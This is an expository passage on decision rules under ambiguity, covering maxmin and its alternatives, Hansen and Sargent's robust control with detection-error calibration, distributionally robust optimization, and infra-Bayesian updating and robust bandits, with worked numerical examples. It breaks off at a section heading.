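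Hill (2013) defends ambiguity models by arguing that dynamic consistency should concern only the contingencies the decision maker envisages. On that view, information never has negative value, provided being offered it does not interfere with other information. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, study people who do not know precisely how a signal arises, and find that the signal's value can be negative, depending on their attitude to ambiguity.

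The objection is strongest in the ticket example because the owner knows how the signal arises. The coin is fair and the rules are clear, yet the owner still prefers not to look. An owner who expects to reconsider after looking must either pay to avoid the signal or sell the ticket for too little.

### Less pessimistic rules for the same set

A person who represents a belief by a set of distributions need not judge options only by the worst distribution in the set. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) compares several decision rules, including the opposite extreme of choosing the option with the highest best-case expectation.

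The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed valuing a bet by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. If the best case has weight w, the bet on black is worth 2w/3, which is less than the 1/3 for red whenever w is below 1/2. The same condition makes "black or yellow" better than "red or yellow". The rule therefore gives the usual choices for anyone who puts more weight on the worst case, and the less common opposite choices for anyone who puts more on the best.

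The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, called E-admissibility, permits an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. Red is best if there are few black balls and black is best if there are many, so the rule permits both. It can disagree with maxmin expected utility, as in the bet on a white ball with a 49% chance. If the bettor can't toss a coin to choose between green and yellow, white has a higher worst case than either, so maxmin expected utility selects it. But under every distribution, at least one of green and yellow has a chance of at least 50%, so E-admissibility rules white out.

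Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast both rules with maximality, which rejects an option only if a single alternative is better under every distribution. Maximality does not reject white, because neither green nor yellow is better than white for every mix.

The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, gives weights μ to the possible distributions. The decision maker works out an option's expected utility under each distribution, applies a function φ, and averages the results:

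value = Σ μ(P) φ(expected utility under P).

If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as utility rises, the decision maker dislikes options whose expected utility varies across the distributions. For example, suppose the urn is equally likely to contain no black balls or 60, and φ is the square root. The bet on black then has a value of ½√0 + ½√(2/3), or 0.408, the same as a known chance of 1/6. The bet on "red or yellow" is as good as a known chance of 0.62. These are worse than the known chances of 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow", so the model gives the usual choices. If φ is a straight line, the model reduces to ordinary expected utility, and as φ bends more sharply, it approaches maxmin expected utility.

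The rules also differ on the Chicago job when the chance of a crash lies between one and ten in a million:

| Rule | Usual choices from the urn | Chicago job |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | Required | Refuse |
| Hurwicz | Required if w is below 1/2 | Accept if w is above about 1/9 |
| E-admissibility | Permitted | Either |
| Smooth ambiguity, equal weights on the extremes | Required if φ is strictly concave | Accept unless φ bends sharply |

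Hurwicz's rule and the smooth model both avoid the New Yorker's excessive caution, but they require someone to supply more numbers. The smooth model needs a probability for each distribution, and a person who had those probabilities could use them to average the distributions and become an ordinary Bayesian. E-admissibility needs no extra numbers, but it often doesn't settle which option to choose.

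Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics that theories of ambiguity aversion have not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational. Nehring proposes that rational people aim for robustness, which depends on the options available and can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. On this view, ambiguity aversion is a "semi-rational" substitute for robustness among people who insist on consistency. Choices that minimize worst-case regret similarly depend on the options available.

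### Acting on a best guess

Some philosophers think the mistake is having a set of probabilities in the first place. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues from a sequence of bets that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities. Suppose someone offers two bets on the next ball, one after the other, and announces both in advance. The first wins $15 if the ball is black and loses $10 otherwise, and the second wins $15 if the ball is not black and loses $10 if it is. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, a person who judges each bet separately may decline both, and Elga considers this irrational.

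This argument is more damaging to E-admissibility than to maxmin expected utility. E-admissibility permits declining the first bet and then declining the second. Someone who uses the maxmin rule and keeps track of earlier bets takes both, because doing so guarantees $5, a better worst case than any other plan offers. But this requires remembering every relevant bet, which someone with precise probabilities doesn't need to do.

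The essay *Should you go with your best guess*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong in 2025, defended the opposite view. It argues that it is sometimes indeterminate whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely, or exactly as likely. If so, people who care about the distant future may be unable to say whether their actions do more good than harm. This position rejects the first of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, that a person can rank any two acts. Maxmin expected utility keeps that axiom, so it always ranks the options, however little the evidence supports the ranking.

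Defenders of best guesses reply that people have to act, and that even a rough guess uses whatever evidence they have. Someone whose answer stays at 50% after a little more evidence may simply be rounding. Ellsberg imagined a Bayesian objecting that cautious people count the worst possibilities twice, since a good estimate already includes them. The imagined reply was that the best judgement rests on very little evidence, and that the cautious rule favours actions whose expected value changes little across the reasonable distributions, without giving up too much expected value under the best guess.

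That reply is convincing for the urn, where the known number of red balls fixes the lowest chances exactly. For the distant future, we have no such number, and the lowest reasonable expectation is as much a guess as the best estimate. If every option might turn out disastrously, the cautious rule ranks them by the worst disaster the decision maker can imagine for each, which is a poor reason to choose one over another.

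## A planner who limits nature to models the data cannot rule out

When the cautious rule was applied to the distant future, no known number limited the worst case. A government or central bank is usually in a better position to set a limit, because it has past data and a model fitted to them. Around 2000, the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control for this kind of planner. Engineers had developed the method to design controls that still work when their model of a machine is slightly wrong.

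The planner has one baseline model, P, and suspects that it is wrong in ways nobody can list. Nature may replace P with any other model Q, but incurs a penalty that increases with the distance between them. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) relates several zero-sum games of this kind to maxmin expected utility.

### The price of leaving the baseline

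The distance is the relative entropy KL(Q, P), the average of ln(q/p) under Q. If u is the planner's utility from an outcome, nature chooses Q to minimize

E_Q[u] + θ KL(Q, P).

Here θ is the price of each nat of relative entropy. The solution takes a few lines:

1. Multiply each outcome's baseline probability by exp(−u/θ). Divide the results by their total, Z = E_P[exp(−u/θ)], so that they add up to 1. Call this distribution Q*.
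2. By construction, ln(q*/p) = −u/θ − ln Z.
3. For any Q, ln(q/p) = ln(q/q*) + ln(q*/p). Averaging under Q gives KL(Q, P) = KL(Q, Q*) − E_Q[u]/θ − ln Z.
4. Multiplying by θ and adding E_Q[u] gives E_Q[u] + θ KL(Q, P) = θ KL(Q, Q*) − θ ln Z.
5. KL(Q, Q*) is never negative and is zero only if Q = Q*. Nature therefore chooses Q*, and the least value is −θ ln E_P[exp(−u/θ)].

The planner picks the action that maximizes this value. Economists call this way of ranking actions multiplier preferences. The worst-case model Q* makes worse outcomes more likely relative to better ones. Hansen and Sargent compare this to Murphy's law in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*.

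Suppose a public project yields a utility of 10, or 0 in a recession, and the baseline chance of a recession is 0.1. The planner could instead choose an option that yields 8 for certain.

| Price θ | Nature's chance of a recession | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.10 | 9.00 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 8.74 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 7.53 |
| 1 | Above 0.999 | 2.30 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0 |

*Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) notes that when θ is very large, nature stays at the baseline and the planner maximizes ordinary expected utility. When θ is close to zero, the planner judges the project by the worst outcome possible under the baseline, however unlikely. The planner switches from the project to the certain payoff when θ falls below about 6.6.

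The calculation is simpler for a payoff that is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying its density by exp(−x/θ) lowers the mean by σ²/θ and leaves the spread unchanged, because

−(x − μ)²/(2σ²) − x/θ and −(x − μ + σ²/θ)²/(2σ²)

differ only by a constant. The planner values the payoff at μ − σ²/(2θ). The worst-case mean is lower than this, but nature's price makes up half of the shift.

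For example, if the planner's payoff is quarterly growth with a baseline mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation σ of 1 percentage point, θ = 5σ gives a worst-case mean of 0.3%.

Choices under one baseline can't show whether the planner doubts the model or trusts it completely but dislikes risk. The logarithm does not affect which plan ranks highest, so a planner who doubts the model in effect maximizes the expected value of −exp(−u/θ), a standard utility function for a risk-averse person. The difference matters for choosing θ, because risk aversion is a matter of taste, whereas doubt about a model should depend on the evidence for it.

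### How easily a test could confuse the two models

Hansen and Sargent choose θ by asking how easily a statistician could tell the worst-case model from the baseline. If the planner would almost certainly have detected the difference in the data, the planner is guarding against a model that is no longer credible.

If θ = 5σ, the two means are 0.2σ apart. With 100 independent observations and two models that are equally likely beforehand, the best test picks the model whose mean is closer to the sample average. The average has a standard error of 0.1σ, which is also the distance from each mean to the halfway point. The test therefore picks the wrong model when the average is more than one standard error from the true mean, in the direction of the other mean. The probability of this, called the detection error probability, is about 16% under either model.

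With 1,000 observations, the same test would confuse the same two models less than 0.1% of the time. To keep the error at 16%, the planner has to raise θ and thereby bring the worst-case model closer to the baseline:

| Observations | Shift in the mean that gives a 16% error | Price θ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4σ | 2.5σ |
| 100 | 0.2σ | 5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.063σ | 15.8σ |
| 10,000 | 0.02σ | 50σ |

This planner therefore becomes less pessimistic with more evidence, unlike the forecaster who minimized worst-case log loss over coin tosses. But the set of models nature can choose from shrinks slowly, and few economies stay the same for the 250 years it takes to collect a thousand quarters of data.

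### Doubt as an explanation for share prices

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, applied this calibration to a puzzle in finance. Risky assets such as shares have a higher expected return than safe ones, by about 0.25 times the standard deviation of their quarterly returns. Ordinary risk aversion explains only a small part of this premium, because total consumption varies little.

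Investors who doubt their model demand an extra return of 0.14 per unit of standard deviation if the average shock to the economy is 0.14 standard deviations worse in their worst-case model than in the baseline. Anderson and colleagues calculated how often a test on 200 quarters of data would pick the wrong one of two such models. They did this for a simple economy with a constant shift and, by simulation, for one in which people save against uncertain income.

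| Shift, and extra return per unit of risk | Detection error, constant shift | Detection error, savings model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 24.0% | 23.1% |
| 0.14 | 16.1% | 14.3% |
| 0.20 | 7.9% | 5.4% |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.40 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

They conclude that plausible doubts can account for a substantial part of the premium, but not all. Explaining the full 0.25 in the simple economy would require a worst-case model so different from the baseline that the test picks the wrong one only about 4% of the time. Whether 4% is too low is a matter of judgement, but the table shows how much doubt each explanation requires.

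The answer also affects how to interpret the premium. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture on later work by Francisco Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, examines whether large premia measure the benefit of smoothing out well-understood fluctuations or of reducing doubts about how consumption grows.

### A fixed radius instead of a price

The planner can also set a limit on relative entropy, KL(Q, P) ≤ r, and let nature choose any Q within it. This relative-entropy ball is an allowed set like those in the earlier games, so the planner follows maxmin expected utility. For a normal payoff, nature can lower the mean by at most σ√(2r). A radius of 0.02 nats allows a shift of 0.2σ, the same shift that θ = 5σ produces.

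The two versions differ when the planner compares plans of different risk. Suppose one plan's payoff has twice the standard deviation of another's. With a fixed radius, nature can shift each plan's mean payoff by 0.2 of that plan's standard deviation, so both worst cases are equally hard to detect. A fixed penalty weight that allows the same shift for the safer plan allows a shift of 0.4 standard deviations for the riskier one, and a test on 100 observations would then pick the wrong model only 2% of the time. A fixed radius therefore better fits the argument that nature should be limited to models the data cannot rule out.

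A fixed penalty on relative entropy has a different advantage, which is that it satisfies Savage's sure-thing principle. The economist Christopher Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, objects that maxmin expected utility violates this principle. Hansen and Sargent cite a 2011 proof by Tomasz Strzalecki that, within a broad family of cautious preferences, only those with a relative-entropy penalty satisfy it.

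In the project example, the certain payoff of 8 is better if the chance of a recession is above 0.2. A test to tell a chance of 0.1 from a chance of 0.2 would be wrong about 22% of the time with 30 years of data, and about 8% with 100 years. A planner who guards against every model that a test would fail to tell from the 0.1 model at least 16% of the time therefore takes the certain payoff after 30 years of data and approves the project after 100.

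### Recent ways to choose the size

Researchers in operations research and machine learning call this approach distributionally robust optimization, and they call the allowed set an ambiguity set. Chen, Berrett and colleagues point out in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) that an ambiguity set can also be a credal set, in which case its worst-case risk is an upper expectation in the theory of imprecise probability.

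A common choice is a radius large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution 95% of the time. With n observations of something that has K possible outcomes, 2n times the relative entropy between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For 100 throws of a die, this gives a radius of about 0.055 nats. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) notes that a smaller ball can still give the desired guarantee, even if it rarely contains the true distribution. This works because the planner needs a reliable bound only on the expected loss, not on all six probabilities. For a single fixed decision, a radius of about 0.019 nats is enough.

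A Bayesian can build the set from a posterior, the probability of each candidate model given the data. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, propose two sets. One is a ball around the posterior's average forecast. The other contains every distribution whose relative entropy from the candidate models, averaged over the posterior, is within some tolerance.

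If the payoff is normally distributed with a known spread and the prior is flat, this second set includes every mean within two standard errors of the estimate at a tolerance of 0.025 for 100 observations, or 0.0025 for 1,000. Dellaporta and colleagues tested both sets on deciding how much stock to order before knowing demand. With few simulated samples, their sets gave better combinations of average cost and variability than an earlier Bayesian method.

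Other methods estimate the size directly from data:

- *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) resamples the data many times, measures how far each resampled distribution is from the reference one, and sets the radius at a chosen confidence level. It combines relative entropy with Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The aim is to reduce the excessive caution that rare extreme events cause when planners use Wasserstein distance alone.
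- *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) derives a radius with one part for calibration error and another for the limited number of simulated scenarios. Both parts shrink to zero as the samples grow.

A radius that shrinks to zero is reasonable if the only problem is too little data, but less so if the future may differ from the past. Chen and colleagues study the latter case, supposing that a share ε of future outcomes comes from an arbitrary distribution. The worst-case expected loss then gives weight ε to the largest possible loss, as in Hodges and Lehmann's compromise, so it is infinite for any positive ε if losses have no upper limit.

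Their remedy is to find a region that contains most of the probability, allow contamination only inside it, and bound the rest separately. By setting aside 1,000 observations to choose the region, a planner can certify with 95% confidence that it contains a required share of the probability, as long as that share is no more than about 96%. The data do not determine ε, because past observations cannot show how different the future will be, so Chen and colleagues choose ε by testing decisions on held-out data.

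### Whether the penalty is arbitrary

The mathematics gives no reason to prefer a detection error of 16% over 10% or 5%. The best defence of calibrating by detection error is that it is much easier to judge than a penalty θ. Anderson and colleagues show that the same θ can give worst-case models that are easy to detect in one economy and hard to detect in another, so they recalibrate θ for each. A planner can at least apply the same standard of evidence everywhere. Hansen and Sargent also suggest tracing how the plan and the worst case change as the penalty varies. For the project, this shows that the choice changes when the worst-case probability of a recession reaches about a third. People who know the economy can then discuss whether that probability is credible.

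*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) makes the penalty depend on past data. The decision maker updates a prior over several models by Bayes' rule but worries that all of them are wrong. The strength of this worry, 1/θ, is proportional to how much better, per observation, the best model in a much wider class fits the data than the original models do. The worry fades if one of the original models is right and persists otherwise.

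In Lanzani's example, a person can bet 1 at even odds on heads or tails, or stay out. The person considers only two chances of heads, 0.9 and 0.4, but the true chance is 0.6. An ordinary Bayesian becomes convinced of 0.4, which fits better than 0.9, and bets on tails forever, losing 0.2 per toss on average. Lanzani's rule sets 1/θ equal to the gap in fit divided by a constant c. The gap settles at 0.081 nats per toss, and the person then stays out if c is below 0.2.

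Lanzani proves that, under certain conditions, a suitable c keeps the long-run average payoff close to or above what the decision maker could have guaranteed, and close to the best possible if one of the models is nearly right. Letting the worry grow much faster or more slowly with the evidence fails in some problems. This is the most convincing reply to the charge of arbitrariness, but it is incomplete because the right c differs from problem to problem.

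A planner with several models also has to decide how much to doubt their prior weights. Hansen and Sargent use one penalty parameter for changes to the weights and another for changes to the models themselves. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) shows that the two penalties combine into a single relative entropy only if the parameters are equal.

### Errors that are hard to detect and errors that matter

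Sims mainly complains that researchers who apply robustness to monetary policy guard against minor errors and ignore major ones. They allow for small mistakes in a model's coefficients but assume that the model is right about whether inflation affects output in the long run. They also ignore the possibility that interest rates reach zero and the central bank loses control of deflation. Sims worries that talk of robustness will distract from these questions.

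A limit on relative entropy still allows nature some serious changes, such as making a rare disaster ten times as likely, without much risk of detection. Suppose the baseline gives a 0.1% chance of a deflationary collapse each quarter. An alternative with a 1% chance is only 0.014 nats away, closer than a model that shifts a normal mean by 0.2σ. A test between the baseline and this alternative on 100 quarters of data would pick the wrong model about 23% of the time.

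But if the baseline gives the collapse zero probability, every model that allows it is infinitely far from the baseline, and nature can never choose such a model. The planner must first give the collapse some probability in the baseline. Past data are also a poor guide to an untried policy, because a model can fit a thousand quarters well and still be wrong about the policy's effects. Sims accepts minimax calculations as "a tool for assessing uncertainty", provided that they do not replace a direct assessment, and this seems right.

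### Different objectives give different worst cases

The worst-case model depends on what the planner wants. With the same data and baseline, a finance ministry that benefits from growth fears that average growth is 0.2σ lower, while a regulator who wants to limit pollution may fear that it is 0.2σ higher. Hansen and Sargent show that, for a forecaster who minimizes squared error and has a normal baseline, the worst case has the same mean but a larger variance, so the best forecast is still the baseline mean. With θ = 10σ², the variance is 25% larger.

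These models cannot all be beliefs about growth, but nobody has to believe them, just as nobody has to believe Wald's least favourable priors. In a 2006 passage that Lanzani quotes, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues call nature's malevolence a "tool for analyzing the fragility of alternative decision rules". In Anderson and colleagues' savings model, for instance, the worst case mostly makes changes in income last longer. The saver's plan already copes well with temporary changes, so the calculation shows that it is weaker against longer-lasting ones.

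As in the earlier games, the robust plan is also a Bayes act against the worst-case model. Anderson and colleagues add that, if the detection error is high, the data give little reason to think that a Bayesian who believes that model is mistaken. This is a good defence of a single plan, but it is weaker for someone who makes many plans, because the worst-case models always err in the direction that is bad for the planner.

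Suppose a government considers twenty independent projects whose payoffs have the same standard deviation, σ, and has 100 observations of each. If it lowers every mean payoff by 0.2σ, a test between the original and lowered models would pick the wrong one 16% of the time using data from one project, but only about four times in a million using data from all twenty. To keep the error at 16% for the whole programme, the government should lower each mean by only about 0.045σ.

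## How an infra-Bayesian agent learns and updates

A government that doubts its economic model can at least limit nature's choice to similar models, but an agent acting among people and machines as complicated as itself may have no complete model that is even roughly right. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, proposed a theory for such agents in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Infra-Bayesianism combines credal sets with reinforcement learning theory, the study of agents that act repeatedly and learn from the results. Kosoy's larger aim is to prove guarantees about how advanced AI systems will behave.

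### Why the truth may be missing from the prior

A Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses, each with exact probabilities for everything the agent might observe. If the true environment is on the list and has a positive prior probability, the agent's predictions converge to the truth. Without this condition, which learning theorists call realizability, convergence is not guaranteed in general. The coin forecaster, for example, could not learn that the tosses alternated, because every hypothesis in the prior treated them as independent.

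Adding hypotheses helps only up to a point. An agent can only calculate with hypotheses that require less computing power than it has. But the world contains the agent, and often other agents at least as complex. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy described Bayesian agents as dogmatically certain that the world is computationally simple, because all their hypotheses are.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that the problem also arises when two similar agents meet. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it. If Alice uses such a strategy, Bob's assumption is false, and vice versa.

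### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set, which can describe one aspect of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example in the interview is an endless sequence of zeros and ones. The hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" is the set of all distributions in which those bits are certain to be 0. The odd-numbered bits can follow any pattern, including one that no computer could produce. A Bayesian who averaged over this set would get definite predictions for the odd bits, which the hypothesis was meant to avoid.

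Partial descriptions can also come from ignoring detail. In the sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Brittany Gelb describes how an agent can merge many states of the world into a few and still have guarantees about its performance. For example, a cleaning robot might record only which room it is in. Its chance of getting through the door depends on where in the room it stands, so the hypothesis gives a range, such as 0.6 to 0.9, instead of one number.

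The agent can still have an ordinary prior over hypotheses. It assumes the worst only within each one. If hypothesis h has prior weight w(h), the value of a plan is

Σ w(h) × (lowest expected payoff of the plan over the distributions in h).

Suppose the agent will see 200 bits. Before each even-numbered bit, it can bet 1 at even odds that the bit will be 0, or stay out. It has two hypotheses: that all the even bits are 0, and that anything at all can happen. Consider the plan of betting every time until the first loss. The plan gains 100 under the informative hypothesis. Under the unrestricted one, the worst result is to lose the first bet, for a payoff of −1. If the informative hypothesis has weight w, the plan is worth

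100w − (1 − w) = 101w − 1,

so it is better than staying out whenever w is above 1/101.

If nature also chose the hypothesis, the worst case would be −1 and the agent would never bet. The prior over hypotheses makes the agent willing to risk a small loss to find out whether a useful regularity holds.

### Keeping account of what did not happen

An infra-Bayesian agent also has to update its beliefs, and conditioning every distribution in a credal set can make it abandon its own best plan. Kosoy and Appel illustrate this in their 2020 introduction with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and the agent has no probabilities for them:

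- In the copy environment, the agent gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In the reverse environment, the agent gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Always saying "tails" has an expected reward of 0.5 in the copy environment and 0.75 in the reverse one. Naming the side that came up has expected rewards of 1 and 0.25. So if the agent can't randomize, the best plan is to say "tails" every time. But if the coin lands heads and the agent conditions on that, each answer gets 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to say "tails".

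The conditioned distributions leave out how much the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails. That amount is higher in the copy environment, so the agent can better afford a bad result there. Infra-Bayesian beliefs record this amount. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the simplest version of the definitions. In place of a probability distribution μ, the agent uses a pair (λμ, b), where λ is a scale and b is an offset, neither of them negative. The value of a payoff f under this pair is

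λ E_μ[f] + b.

The lower expectation of f is its smallest value over all the pairs in the agent's set. An ordinary distribution is a pair with scale 1 and offset 0.

Let L be 1 in the cases that fit an observation and 0 in all others, and let g be the payoff that the agent's plan would have brought in those other cases. The update is

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λ E_μ[(1 − L)g]).

The agent keeps the part of the distribution that fits the observation, without scaling it back up to 1. It adds the expected payoff from the outcomes the observation rules out to the offset. After the coin lands heads, both environments have a scale of 1/2. The offset is 0.5 for the copy environment and 0.25 for the reverse one, given that the agent would have said "tails" after tails.

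| Environment | Offset | Value of saying "heads" | Value of saying "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| Reverse | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 |
| Lowest | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it planned. The update is dynamically consistent because the values in the table are the expected rewards of the two complete plans. For any pair, the value after the update is the expected payoff from the observed branch plus the expected payoff from the rest. This sum equals the value of the whole plan before the observation.

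The agent then rescales all values so that a payoff of 0 has a lower expectation of 0 and a payoff of 1 has a lower expectation of 1. Here it subtracts 0.25 and divides by 0.5, so "heads" is worth 0 and "tails" is worth 0.5. Rescaling doesn't change which answer is better. If every hypothesis contains a single distribution, the whole procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

The offset also explains how the agent with the 200 bits learns. One member of the unrestricted hypothesis gives the first even bit probability 1 of being 1. If the bit turns out to be 0, this member has scale 0 and offset −1, so the worst case under the unrestricted hypothesis remains −1 as long as the agent never risks finishing below −1. Neither betting again nor stopping risks this, so the unrestricted hypothesis no longer affects the choice between them. The informative hypothesis favours betting, so the agent bets again.

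### The forecast of 1/3 in the Monty Hall game

In the Monty Hall game with log loss, the infra-Bayesian update keeps the planned forecast of 1/3 for door 1. A contestant who started afresh after seeing the open door would change it to 1/2.

Suppose the host opens door 3. The contestant had planned to give door 1 a probability of 1/3 if the host opened door 2. Because the update turns mixtures of hosts into mixtures of the updated pairs, the contestant has to track only the two extreme hosts, one who never opens door 3 when he has a choice and one who always does. The game uses losses, so the largest value is now the worst.

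| Host, when he has a choice | Car behind door 1 and door 3 opens | Car behind door 2 and door 3 opens | Offset: expected loss from shows where door 2 opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opens door 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.723 |
| Always opens door 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.195 |

The first host opens door 2 in two-thirds of shows, so more of the contestant's expected loss comes from those shows. Adding the loss from the present forecast gives these totals, in bits:

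| Forecast for door 1 | Total with the first host | Total with the second host | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.862 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1/3 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| 1/2 | 1.057 | 0.862 | 1.057 |

The best forecast is 1/3, and its worst case is the 0.918 bits that the plan guaranteed before the host opened a door.

The update needs the offset as well as the scale. If the contestant ignored the offset column, the second host would look worse for every forecast, and the contestant would answer 1/2 again. The answer would also depend on an irrelevant constant in the score. If the show gave every contestant a bonus of 2 points and then subtracted the log loss, the cautious forecast for door 1 would fall to 1/4 without the offset, because nature would gain by making door 3 open less often. With the offset, the bonus counts in both branches and the forecast stays at 1/3.

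The update preserves a good plan, but the contestant has to find that plan before the game starts. If the contestant had planned to give door 1 a probability of 1/2 after door 2 opened, the offsets would be different and the best forecast after door 3 opened would also be 1/2. For any planned forecast up to 1/2, the best response is to give door 1 the same probability after the other door opens. The best of these plans is to forecast 1/3 in both cases.

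### Bandits with an adversary inside each hypothesis

To show how fast an agent can learn, Kosoy and colleagues study a simpler setting. In a bandit problem, named after the one-armed bandits in casinos, an agent repeatedly chooses among the same options and learns from the results. In an ordinary bandit, each option has a fixed distribution of rewards. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to each option x. Nature first picks the true hypothesis h*, which the agent doesn't know. Then, in each of T rounds:

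1. The agent chooses an option x.
2. Nature chooses a distribution from h*(x).
3. The agent sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution and receives the reward r(x, y).

Nature can choose a different distribution every time and can respond to everything the agent has done. The guaranteed value of an option under h, and the best guarantee available to someone who knows that h is true, are

v_h(x) = min over P in h(x) of E_P[r(x, y)],

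V_h = max over x of v_h(x).

The agent's regret is T × V_h* minus its expected total reward. The benchmark is therefore someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what nature will do within it.

For example, suppose a commuter chooses between the train and the car each day and gets a reward of 1 for arriving on time. The commuter has two hypotheses about the chance of being on time:

| Hypothesis | Train | Car | V_h |
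|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.7, by train |
| B | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6, by car |

A good learner acts as if the hypothesis with the best guarantee is true, and plans for the worst case that hypothesis allows. Hypothesis A has the higher guarantee, so the commuter starts by taking the train. If the train is on time on at least 70% of days, the commuter has no reason to switch. The commuter may never find out which hypothesis is true, but has no regret under either.

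Now suppose that B is true and the train is on time only half the time. After 25 days, the observed rate has a standard error of 0.1, so a rate near 0.5 is two standard errors below 0.7, the minimum under A. The commuter rejects A and switches to the car. Over those 25 days, the commuter has about 2.5 fewer on-time arrivals than at the benchmark rate of 0.6. Nature can delay the rejection of A for long only by keeping the train's on-time rate close to 0.7. At a rate of 0.69, for example, the commuter might take years to notice that A is false, but would still do better than the benchmark.

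Someone who also assumed the worst about which hypothesis holds could guarantee only 0.55 by taking the train on a randomly chosen quarter of days. That person would never learn from the train's punctuality, and would fall short of the benchmark by up to 0.15 a day if hypothesis A were true.

### How much regret the agent can avoid

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, ask which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn in this way. They count a set as learnable if some algorithm keeps regret over T rounds below a constant times T^p, for some p less than 1, whichever hypothesis in the set is true. Regret per round then shrinks to zero as T grows.

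Their answer depends on how much regret a hypothesis can cause while remaining hard to distinguish from what the agent currently believes. This requires an unusual measure of distance that depends on direction, because a wide hypothesis allows everything that a narrower one within it allows, but not the reverse. In the train example, A allows punctuality rates from 0.7 to 0.9, and B allows rates from 0.4 to 0.9. Every rate that fits A also fits B, so the distance from A to B is zero. The distance from B to A is positive because some rates, such as 0.5, fit only B.

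Appel and Kosoy define the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which measures the agent's regret under hypotheses within roughly a distance ε of its belief when it chooses as well as possible. The hypotheses are learnable if this coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the agent can estimate well enough, but not if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. The upper and lower bounds on regret can differ. When the coefficient shrinks in proportion to √ε, for instance, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) but the lower bound only as √T.

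The estimation uses a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's forecasts when they conflict with that hypothesis. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecasts kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually have more than the total wealth, which is impossible. This limits the total error over all rounds, measured by a squared distance between distributions, to ln(2N/δ) for N hypotheses and a failure probability of δ. For 1,000 hypotheses and a failure probability of 1%, the limit is about 12 however many rounds there are, and doubling the number of hypotheses raises it by only about 0.7.

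The market also needs a bettor who always bets that rewards will be lower than forecast. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees at least 0.7, the actual rate is 0.8 and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor has nothing to correct, but the pessimistic bettor profits until the forecast comes down.

This method improved the known regret bounds in two cases. For robust bandits with a linear structure, the bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the set of hypotheses instead of its square. For tasks that restart after each episode and let nature influence every step, regret over T episodes is at most of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. The earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, so the improvement is large if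 the other factors are modest.

An agent that maximizes its prior-weighted value has the lowest average regret under the prior. If some algorithm has a regret of at most R under every hypothesis, the agent's average regret is therefore also at most R. Because worst-case regret is never negative, the agent's regret under a hypothesis with weight w is at most R/w. This bound is 100R for a hypothesis with a weight of 1%, which is a reason not to give useful hypotheses very small weights.

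### A learner that runs in reasonable time

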